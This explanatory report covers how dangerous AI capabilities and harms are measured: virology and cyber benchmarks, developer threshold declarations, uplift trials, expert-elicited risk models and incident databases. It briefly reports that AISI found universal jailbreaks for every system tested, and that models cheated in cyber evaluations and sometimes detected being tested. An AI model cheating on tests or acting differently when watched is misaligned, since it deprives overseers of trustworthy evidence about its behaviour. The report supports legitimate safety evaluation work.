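The Virology Capabilities Test focuses on practical knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with 322 questions, many with images, about problems in virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they pick out every true one. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

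Many of the questions describe ordinary laboratory problems, so the same knowledge helps people who develop vaccines and people who want to grow a dangerous virus. A high score also does not show whether a beginner could follow the advice with real equipment, which AISI has examined in laboratory studies with beginners. The expert average is low partly because the scoring is strict, so scoring twice that average does not make a model twice as useful in a laboratory.

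### Developers' threshold declarations

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
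- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's highest rating for its models' cybersecurity capabilities rose from High to Critical in about seven months. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, then unreleased. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

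OpenAI based the September decision on several tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. These flaws were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

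OpenAI's assessment of Astra went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in only 25 days. OpenAI attributes the change to further evidence and evaluations, so the dates reflect its growing confidence as well as Astra's skill. A cautious developer would announce a step as soon as it could not rule one out, while another with the same model might wait for proof. A chart of their announcements would then show a difference in capability that did not exist.

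Anthropic's declarations raise the same difficulty. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections as a precaution, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons (CB-1) and one for help with novel ones (CB-2). Neither corresponds to a level in OpenAI's framework, so nobody can rank the two companies' models by the thresholds they have crossed.

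Companies also revise their frameworks. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, had four levels, but a revision in April 2025 kept only High and Critical, so the ratings no longer show a rise from Low to Medium. The scale also has no level above Critical. According to AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both meet that threshold, although the newer model solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took.

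The developer also makes the decision, and it has reasons to decide either way. A declaration can delay a release and require expensive safeguards, but it also advertises a powerful product. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes skeptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating the abilities of its Mythos models. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. The test results bear on whether Mythos was exceptional, but the lack of a catastrophe reflects access and safeguards as well as the model's skill.

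Outside tests can check a developer's declaration. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (News, 2026) reports that AISI's results on Zero Energy supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. This evidence came three months after OpenAI's announcement and applies mainly to the second of the two conditions, new attacks on protected targets.

Safeguards can improve along with the rating. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. The share that gets through falls from 41% to 8.5%, almost fivefold. If that held in real use and nothing else changed, it would offset an almost fivefold rise in uplift. Real attackers may choose different methods and keep trying until one works, so the actual reduction could be much smaller.

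### What these tests add to the general curves

Dangerous skills may rise with general ability. The doubling times for cyber and software tasks since late 2024 differ by only half a month, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* suggests that cyber gains may come from broader advances in reasoning and coding. If so, a separate cyber series would add little information about the pace of progress.

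*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, raised this problem for AI safety benchmarks. It collected dozens of models' scores on standard capability benchmarks and used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the single combination of scores that best accounted for the differences between models. It then measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed this general capability score. Many followed it closely, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored higher, and a higher score on that test counts as less safe.

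A strong correlation with general ability is not a flaw in a dangerous-capability test, because general ability may produce the skills that could do harm, which the test is meant to detect. But the correlation does limit how much weight the series deserve as separate evidence. If a general index and a cyber score rise together because of the same improvement in reasoning, counting them as two independent warnings overstates the evidence.

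A later comparison by AISI gave a different result for safeguards. Models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks in a public competition (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

AISI's attacks on safeguards show how much that effort can matter. AISI searches for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. In tests of two models released six months apart, finding one that worked on biological questions took 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one. But AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and defenses outside biology are often weaker. Nobody could have predicted the improvement, or its unevenness across subjects, from a general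 capability curve.

Dangerous-capability tests are most useful for showing which skills AI models have gained. Models beat experts on AISI's biology questions in 2024, completed their first expert-level cyber tasks in 2025 and solved a well-protected simulated network in 2026. A general index that rises steadily doesn't show when models reached each of these points. Governments and companies need those dates to decide what to protect first. The NCSC used the Zero Energy result to advise British organizations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

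### How the tests fail

AISI's cyber horizon has the same ceiling problem as METR's. It depends heavily on six tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth reliably once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

Harder tests solve this problem only temporarily and make scores harder to compare over time. The two Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, so it cannot show how much further their abilities go. Zero Energy also differs from The Last Ones in its defenses, goal and starting position. AISI plans to strengthen the simulated network's isolation and test models from both outside and inside it, so scores on the next version will not be directly comparable either.

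Fixed token limits keep test conditions equal, but they also distort the trend, because newer models gain more from extra compute and an old limit hides a growing share of what they can do. AISI found that raising the limits changed both the measured capability and how fast the best models appeared to improve. A real attacker would choose a budget according to the value of the target rather than keep to the limit used in earlier tests.

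Cheating can inflate these scores too, and AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes their results a less reliable guide to their behavior in real use.

A series of test results cannot show changes in skills that nobody tested. In its first attempts at Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck on ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could attack the equipment. The Last Ones does not penalize actions that would set off alarms, so it cannot measure stealth. Zero Energy has no cloud services, which most real organizations use, and no employees whom an attacker could deceive. It also tests models working alone, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

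## From test scores to estimates of harm

Researchers have two ways to get from a model's test scores to an estimate of the harm it could add: uplift trials and quantitative risk models. To build a risk model, they split a harmful act into steps, estimate how AI changes each step and combine the results into an expected loss.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups that attempt the same task. The comparison group gets ordinary tools such as a search engine, and the AI group gets the same tools plus an AI model. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a performance gap too large for chance to explain must come from the AI. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that requires similar skills.

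Researchers can report uplift as the difference between the success rates with and without AI, p1 − p0, or as their ratio, p1/p0. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems. But estimating harm requires the difference, because equal ratios can correspond to very different amounts of harm. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 50% at an easy task and from 0.1% to 0.5% at a hard one. The ratio is 5 in both cases, but in 1,000 attempts at each task, AI adds 400 successes at the easy one and only 4 at the hard one.

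The comparison group's success rate also limits how high the ratio can go. If half the group succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 2. If nobody in the group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that AI has given people an ability they lacked. In a small trial, though, the group may have had no successes by chance. With a true success rate of 2%, this will happen 36% of the time in a group of 50.

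The meaning of an uplift result depends on which tools the comparison group gets. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what people could already do, and that baseline changes as AI spreads. Suppose 5% of people succeed with a search engine, 10% with last year's AI models and 12% with a new one. The new model adds 7 percentage points over the search engine but only 2 over the AI that people already had. A company deciding whether to release the model has reason to use the smaller figure. But if every company does so, ten releases that each add 2 points will raise success by 20 points without any single release looking dangerous.

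### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what was then the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a stand-in virus, one that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

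The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines and videos, but filters blocked AI tools. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. These included OpenAI's o3, which had outscored most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

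The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, the 128 who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
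| A typical task, estimated by pooling all five | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result is a difference of −1.4 percentage points, which corresponds to one person. The interval around the ratio ranges from a large drop in success to more than a doubling.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. An analysis chosen after the fact deserves less weight than a planned one, but the other statistical models they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

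The AI group made more partial progress, too. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

The chat logs and surveys suggest why the gains were small. AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. AI users asked for materials sooner than the internet group and chose the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle them. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

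Hong and colleagues had planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted 12% and 27%, which was also far too high. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Whether that makes the trial too small depends on how large an uplift would be alarming. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that a safety trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern, such as a fivefold rise. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, meeting that standard takes roughly 50 people per group for a fivefold rise and more than 400 for a doubling. The trial was large enough for a fivefold rise but much too small for a doubling, which would matter a great deal for an attack that could kill thousands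 of people.

The setting also differed from a real attempt. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and participants did not have to obtain materials secretly or combine the separate tasks into one project. Those obstacles would lower success with or without AI, so they could either increase or decrease uplift. Better-trained users or software built around the models could also increase uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

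### Why AISI found a fivefold gain

By contrast, AISI found that with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus from scratch as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Low statistical power alone can't explain why the two results differ. If the share of people completing the core tasks had risen fivefold from 6.6%, about 25 people in Hong's AI group would have completed them, but only four did. The results more likely differ because AISI's figure is for writing a plan and Hong's is for carrying one out.

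A large advantage in planning can almost disappear in the laboratory, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in one afternoon 16% of people write a workable plan with the internet and 80% do so with AI. Over eight weeks the internet group narrows the gap, and 70% have a workable plan, compared with 90% of the AI group. If 8% of the people with a workable plan in each group then complete the laboratory work, the final success rates are 5.6% and 7.2%. The ratio between the groups falls from 5 to 1.3, and in groups the size of Hong's the gap is about one person.

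The models may differ too. AISI's figure comes from a report on two years of research, and Transformer doesn't name the models behind it or give the number of participants or an uncertainty interval. So some of the gap could come from stronger models or from chance.

Transformer also quotes AISI's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. Hong's trial agrees, since four novices with AI completed the core tasks, but five novices without AI completed them too. Success with AI is therefore evidence of uplift only if a comparison group without AI does worse.

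Which figure is the better guide to danger depends on where would-be attackers get stuck. The fivefold gain in planning is more relevant if most of them give up because they cannot work out what to do, while Hong's result is more relevant if most of them fail at the lab work. A trained biologist who has never worked with viruses might gain more from AI help than any novice, because someone with laboratory experience can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question.

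### Turning a benchmark score into a probability

Trials cannot cover every threat. In their work on cyber risk, Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of a government's best hackers spying on a defense company, or test a model that does not exist yet. Risk models rely on expert judgment instead. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they would prefer a formula that calculates risk directly from capability, but without one, they follow the nuclear power industry in asking experts for estimates.

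The nonprofit SaferAI, where Murray works, first tried the approach on a single step of an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that has used a deceptive email to get into a large company's systems and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

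Cybersecurity experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if they used an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They estimated 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest challenges.

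Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For a model able to solve a challenge that took humans about four hours, the final estimates were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other. The more worried group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a lot. The other group thought that isolated puzzles are poor evidence about real malware development, where many problems interact, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Everyone had seen the same benchmark results, so more puzzles of the same kind would not have settled the argument.

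The sample was also tiny. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what they were asked. Participants had 15 minutes per task, including discussion, and some felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty raised their estimates.

### A ransomware model with its numbers

SaferAI's later cyber models cover whole attacks. One of the nine scenarios is a ransomware attack, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. The attackers are groups of about ten professionals, and the targets are companies with 75 to 250 employees. The calculation for attackers who don't use AI is as follows.

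| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 |
| Loss per successful attack | About $0.8 million |
| Expected loss per year | About $102 million |

The loss per attack is $650,000 in recovery costs plus $165,000 in ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000.

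The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at each step, because the attackers must succeed at every one. Murray and colleagues give them an 85% chance of mapping the company's network, 65% of spreading through it, 90% of collecting the data, 90% of keeping control of their malware and 80% of encrypting the files and disabling backups. Those five chances multiply to about 36%, so the chances for the remaining steps, which include breaking in and gaining administrator rights, must multiply to about 18%. Perfect AI help with mapping the network could raise the overall chance by a factor of only 1.18, so AI could increase the danger more at the harder steps.

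To account for AI, the experts estimate each uncertain factor again at five levels of capability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task that a model can solve. They use tasks from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws, to inform their estimates for breaking in, and tasks from Cybench to inform those for spreading through the network. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range.

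A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a distribution of possible losses. Because all the values in each run come from one expert, the distribution reflects the tendency of pessimistic experts to be pessimistic about every factor.

With AI of late 2025, the most likely total was about $103 million a year, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.75 billion. For a model able to solve every task in both benchmarks, the most likely total was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million total is not directly comparable to the $102 million total without AI, because the $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. When Murray and colleagues compared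 averages, current AI increased the expected loss in this scenario and six others.

These ranges come from AI models simulating cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts estimated the same scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimates of AI's effect on total losses were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

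### How far to trust the results

Trials measure people's actual performance, but the results go out of date quickly. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later. If AI capability grew as fast as METR's time horizon, which doubles about every four months, it nearly tripled in between. The trial was also expensive. Participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and the researchers paid them by the hour.

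A trial can remain useful after the tested models are obsolete, because it measures human limits as well as the model's. A newer model does not make a novice's hands steadier or teach the person to recognize contaminated cells. Hong's result also remains useful because it showed that high scores on virology questions can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner. But it does not set an upper limit on the uplift from newer models. Wrong DNA sequences were one of the main obstacles in 2025, and a model that gets them right could change the result.

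Researchers can apply risk models to any AI model, but they have few outcomes to check the estimates against. Murray and colleagues did check their baseline figures for ransomware without AI. The ten groups in their model would collect about $20 million a year in ransom. If the other members of an estimated 3,000-person ransomware workforce earned as much per head, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims paid in 2024. This supports the baseline but not the estimated effect of AI. To check that effect, researchers would need to know which attacks used AI and how many failed, but criminals rarely reveal their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks.

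Some results look like artifacts of the method. In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the estimated loss was lower with current AI than without it. The simulated experts' stated reason was that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, which removes the rare, very costly outcomes and lowers the average even if AI has no effect. Human experts also made odd estimates. One estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value.

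The cyber models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond, and both assumptions push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that determined attackers can still get around most safeguards, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. The models also leave out new kinds of attack and do not treat rare catastrophes separately, which pushes the estimates down. They can cover only scenarios that somebody has written down, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

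SaferAI's main defense is that explicit numbers show where experts disagree. A company that releases a model because its test scores seem acceptable is also guessing about harm, but nobody can see which step the guess depends on. In the malware study, writing down estimates revealed that the experts disagreed about what the puzzles measure, which a trial could investigate. This is a good argument for building risk models, but it does not justify relying on the dollar totals. In the ransomware scenario, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, so a decision-maker cannot use the total to judge whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost.

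### Whether either method could produce a series

Updating a risk model takes little work, because researchers can use a new AI model's benchmark scores to select one of the existing estimates. But if they update nothing else, the estimated loss changes only when the scores do, so a chart of it over time tracks capability, expressed in dollars. It would track risk separately from capability only if researchers also used new data to update the number of attackers, the losses and the strength of safeguards.

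The scale also stops working once a model can solve every task in the benchmark, and experts then have to start again with harder tasks. Doing this for the ransomware scenario alone takes about 50 estimates from each expert and weeks or months of work. Simulated experts are faster, but their estimates were so far below the human experts' that switching to them partway through a series would make risk appear to drop.

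A trial is harder to repeat than a test. Detecting a change in uplift between two trials would require groups about twice as large as detecting an effect of the same size within one trial, because chance affects both results. Counting completed steps instead of finished projects would help, since every participant would then contribute information. Trials of written plans would be cheaper still, but they leave out the laboratory work, where most of Hong's participants failed.

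The comparison group will also change over time. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search results, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use of AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary tools, a group without it will resemble real attackers less and less. Researchers could keep that group as a fixed reference and add a second group that uses last year's models, but this would require more participants.

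Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmarks to fill the gaps between trials. Their formula predicts uplift as a weighted sum of benchmark scores:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. They would then run a new trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. But estimating the weights takes more trials than there are benchmarks in the formula, and those trials must have comparable tasks and participants. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, AI companies' published studies often have too few participants or no comparison group, and their methods differ too much for researchers to combine the results.

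A realistic series would therefore be perhaps one trial a year, with the same tasks and an internet-only group each time, and a risk model with estimates based on those trials where possible. With groups the size of Hong's, the trials could show a jump in uplift from 1.4 to 5, but probably not a rise from 1.4 to 2.

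## How AI incidents are counted, and what the counts can show

Incident databases are lagging indicators because they list harm that has reportedly happened, whereas uplift trials and risk models estimate harm that people could do with AI. Most published totals come from the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020 and is compiled by human editors, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which software compiles from world news.

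### From a news report to an incident number

In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies reportedly crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the crashes as Incidents 1567 and 1568 of the AI Incident Database. An event can enter the database only after someone publishes a report about it, usually a news story. Someone then submits the report, and an editor decides whether AI was involved and whether the event is new. A new event gets its own number, and later reports about it go under the same number. The Chicago crashes got their numbers at least five weeks after they happened.

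The AI Incident Database has a low threshold for what counts as an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near miss that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. This includes unproven allegations and events in which nobody was hurt.

Editors have more trouble deciding how many incidents to count in one event. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits, and many children ended up in foster care. Editors could count the whole scandal as one incident or count each family's case separately. Atherton's list counts Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, as one incident, the same as a robot that reportedly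 kicked a boy at a demonstration.

Incident counts can also understate repeated failures. A chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times, and the database's founders proposed filing near-identical events as "variants" of a known incident. If the mistake then affects ten times as many people, the number of incidents may not change.

### The OECD's automated scan

The OECD uses several AI models to do what the database's editors do by hand:

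1. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. The monitor retrieves the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
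4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them.

The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to show up as a separate event, so the monitor may count a long scandal or court case several times.

Some entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contain errors. Of 17 entries dated December 1, 2026, six are hazards, including a Danish central bank warning about cyber risks and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center in orbit. One entry labeled as an incident combines real cyberattacks on the Canadian government with a UK test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated network. The Canadian attacks also have a separate entry, so the monitor appears to have counted them twice.

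### Both series have risen steeply

| Series | How it finds events | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions and human editors | 233 incidents in 2024 | 362 incidents in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | Automated scan of news in many languages | n/a | 435 incidents in January 2026, a monthly record at the time |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the database's 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. According to the AI Index, the OECD monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, about eleven times the database's monthly average for 2025.

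The two series move in the same direction, but they are not independent. Both start from news coverage, so both will rise if journalists write more about AI failures.

Stanford HAI also has survey data, collected with the consultancy McKinsey, that does not depend on news coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organizations reported AI incidents, but among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This also suggests that the number of incidents is rising. The survey covers only problems that businesses noticed and were willing to admit, and it would miss most harm to the public.

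### What a 55% rise could mean

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

Recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

The harm rate is how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, for example per mile driven or per conversation. Someone who wants to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use needs the harm rate, but only the recorded total is public.

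The AI Incident Database's annual count rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase of 129. If incidents happened independently, the difference between two such years would have a standard deviation of about 24. The table shows what the rise would mean under different assumptions about changes in use and reporting. Those changes are invented, and only the two annual counts are real.

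| Assumed change in use | Assumed reporting probability | True incidents | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% in both years | Up 55% | Up 55% |
| Doubled | 10% in both years | Up 55% | Down 22% |
| None | Rose from 10% to 15% | Up 3.6% | Up 3.6% |
| Doubled | Rose from 10% to 15% | Up 3.6% | Down 48% |
| None | Fell from 10% to 8% | Up 94% | Up 94% |

In the second row, a person who uses AI as often as before is safer, even though society as a whole has 55% more incidents. A hospital choosing whether to adopt a tool needs to know the harm per use, while a government planning how many investigators to hire needs to know the total.

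The third row shows that a small change in reporting could account for the rise. If 10% of incidents were reported, the 233 recorded incidents would represent 2,330 actual ones. If 15% were reported, the 362 recorded incidents would represent 2,413. Nobody knows the real reporting probability, and it could rise five percentage points because a few more people submit reports or a news topic becomes popular.

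Reporting could also get worse. Once deepfake scams become routine, newspapers may stop covering each one, and the count would level off while the harm kept growing. An AI Incident Database (2026) roundup describes the record as "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

### The denominator problem

Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use would adjust for exposure, but for most kinds of AI nobody knows how much it is used. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field.

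Hiring software shows that we can know who uses a system without knowing how much they use it. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems. That figure can hardly rise, but the number of hiring decisions that AI influences could still grow many times over. Employers don't have to disclose when they use AI to help screen candidates, and vendors don't report how many candidates their products screen.

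To calculate a rate of deepfake incidents, people would first have to agree on the denominator. It could be the number of fakes made, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do harm. A fake seen by a million people adds one to the first count and a million to the second.

Hospitals keep better records than most AI users, but they also have to choose what to divide the number of harms by. Santoro proposes three possible denominators: every output an AI system produces, every clinical decision that AI informs, and every patient visit in which AI is active. If a hypothetical hospital recorded 10 harms in a year with 1 million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 10,000 visits, its harm rate would be 0.001% per output, 0.02% per decision or 0.1% per visit. If it then ran the same software twice as often on the same patients and still recorded 10 harms, the rate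 per output would halve, although the patients would be no safer.

A vendor could therefore choose the denominator that makes its product look best. Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-informed decisions if their record systems flagged AI recommendations, but most systems do not. The number of AI-informed decisions seems the most useful of the three denominators, because it covers the occasions when AI could have changed a patient's care.

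Even a good rate cannot show that AI caused the harm, because some patients do badly without AI too. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar patients treated with and without it. An average can also hide differences between groups. Santoro wants hospitals to break the rates down by race, gender and insurance status, since a system could become safer overall while becoming more dangerous for some patients.

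### How editors' research changes the count

The AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026. Atherton explains that one cluster came about because he read about AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, then searched the local press and worked backward through older stories. He warns against treating this cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurs in Kosovo.

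At least 15 of the 148 newly numbered incidents concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. They include 14 of the 25 entries in the roundup's category for political influence operations. A chart of that category would show it more than doubling because one editor researched Kosovo. The research made the database more complete, since the earlier incidents had received little or no attention abroad, but it also made political influence operations in Kosovo more likely to be reported.

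Later research also changes the counts for past years. At least 37 of the 148 incidents date from 2025 and four from 2024. Adding them to Stanford HAI's totals would give 399 for 2025 and 237 for 2024, a rise of 68% instead of 55%. Stanford HAI cautions that its totals may not match the database's current ones, because the data for earlier years is still being updated.

The OECD's series has a different kind of break. The monitor switched from older machine-learning techniques to its present method in November 2024, and has been relabeling its older entries with the new method. Counts from 2023 and 2025 can be safely compared only once that work is finished. Replacing the language models that sort the entries could cause another break, because a new model may classify incidents and hazards differently.

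### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD monitor's one available denominator is the total number of AI-related news events. In a January 2026 conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their rate relative to all AI events "remains stable". According to the monitor's website, however, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Measuring incidents as a share of all AI events partly corrects for media attention. If newspapers double their coverage of AI, they will probably report more incidents even if no more occur. A stable share suggests that growing attention to AI could account for much of the rise in the monitor's count.

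But the share of AI news events that are incidents doesn't measure how often using AI causes harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that monthly incidents rise from 300 to 450 while AI news events double from 30,000 to 60,000. Incidents have risen by half, but their share has fallen from 1% to 0.75%. If the extra news is mostly about investment and new products, it is weak evidence of how often people use AI. The share would fall even if AI use had not grown and each use had become more dangerous.

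The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. It finds that the share of coverage is increasing for some themes, fluctuating for others and declining for the rest. Because the shares add up to 100%, a surge in deepfake stories can lower the share for privacy even if privacy incidents are becoming more common.

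### Sorting incidents by severity

A wrongful arrest and a fabricated quotation count equally in a total of incidents. To address this, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. A language model reads the reports and assigns the categories. The severity ratings are based on a harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm.

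Severity ratings could help test whether better reporting explains a rise in incidents. Journalists are much more likely to report a death than a minor error, so the reporting probability for deaths is probably already high and has less room to rise. If deaths were rising as fast as all incidents, better reporting would be a less convincing explanation. But severe incidents are few, and a rise from 9 deaths to 14, also about 55%, could easily happen by chance.

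For now the ratings support only rough comparisons. The MIT team has checked samples of the model's work and corrected errors, but it has not completed a systematic validation. The model also depends on what the reports contain, and early news stories often leave out how badly someone was hurt. Because the tracker uses the same incidents as the database, it has the same gaps in coverage.

### Treating incidents like an epidemic

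Public-health agencies have long had to decide when to act based on incomplete counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to AI in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They try to place each kind of harm in one of six phases rather than estimate an exact risk.

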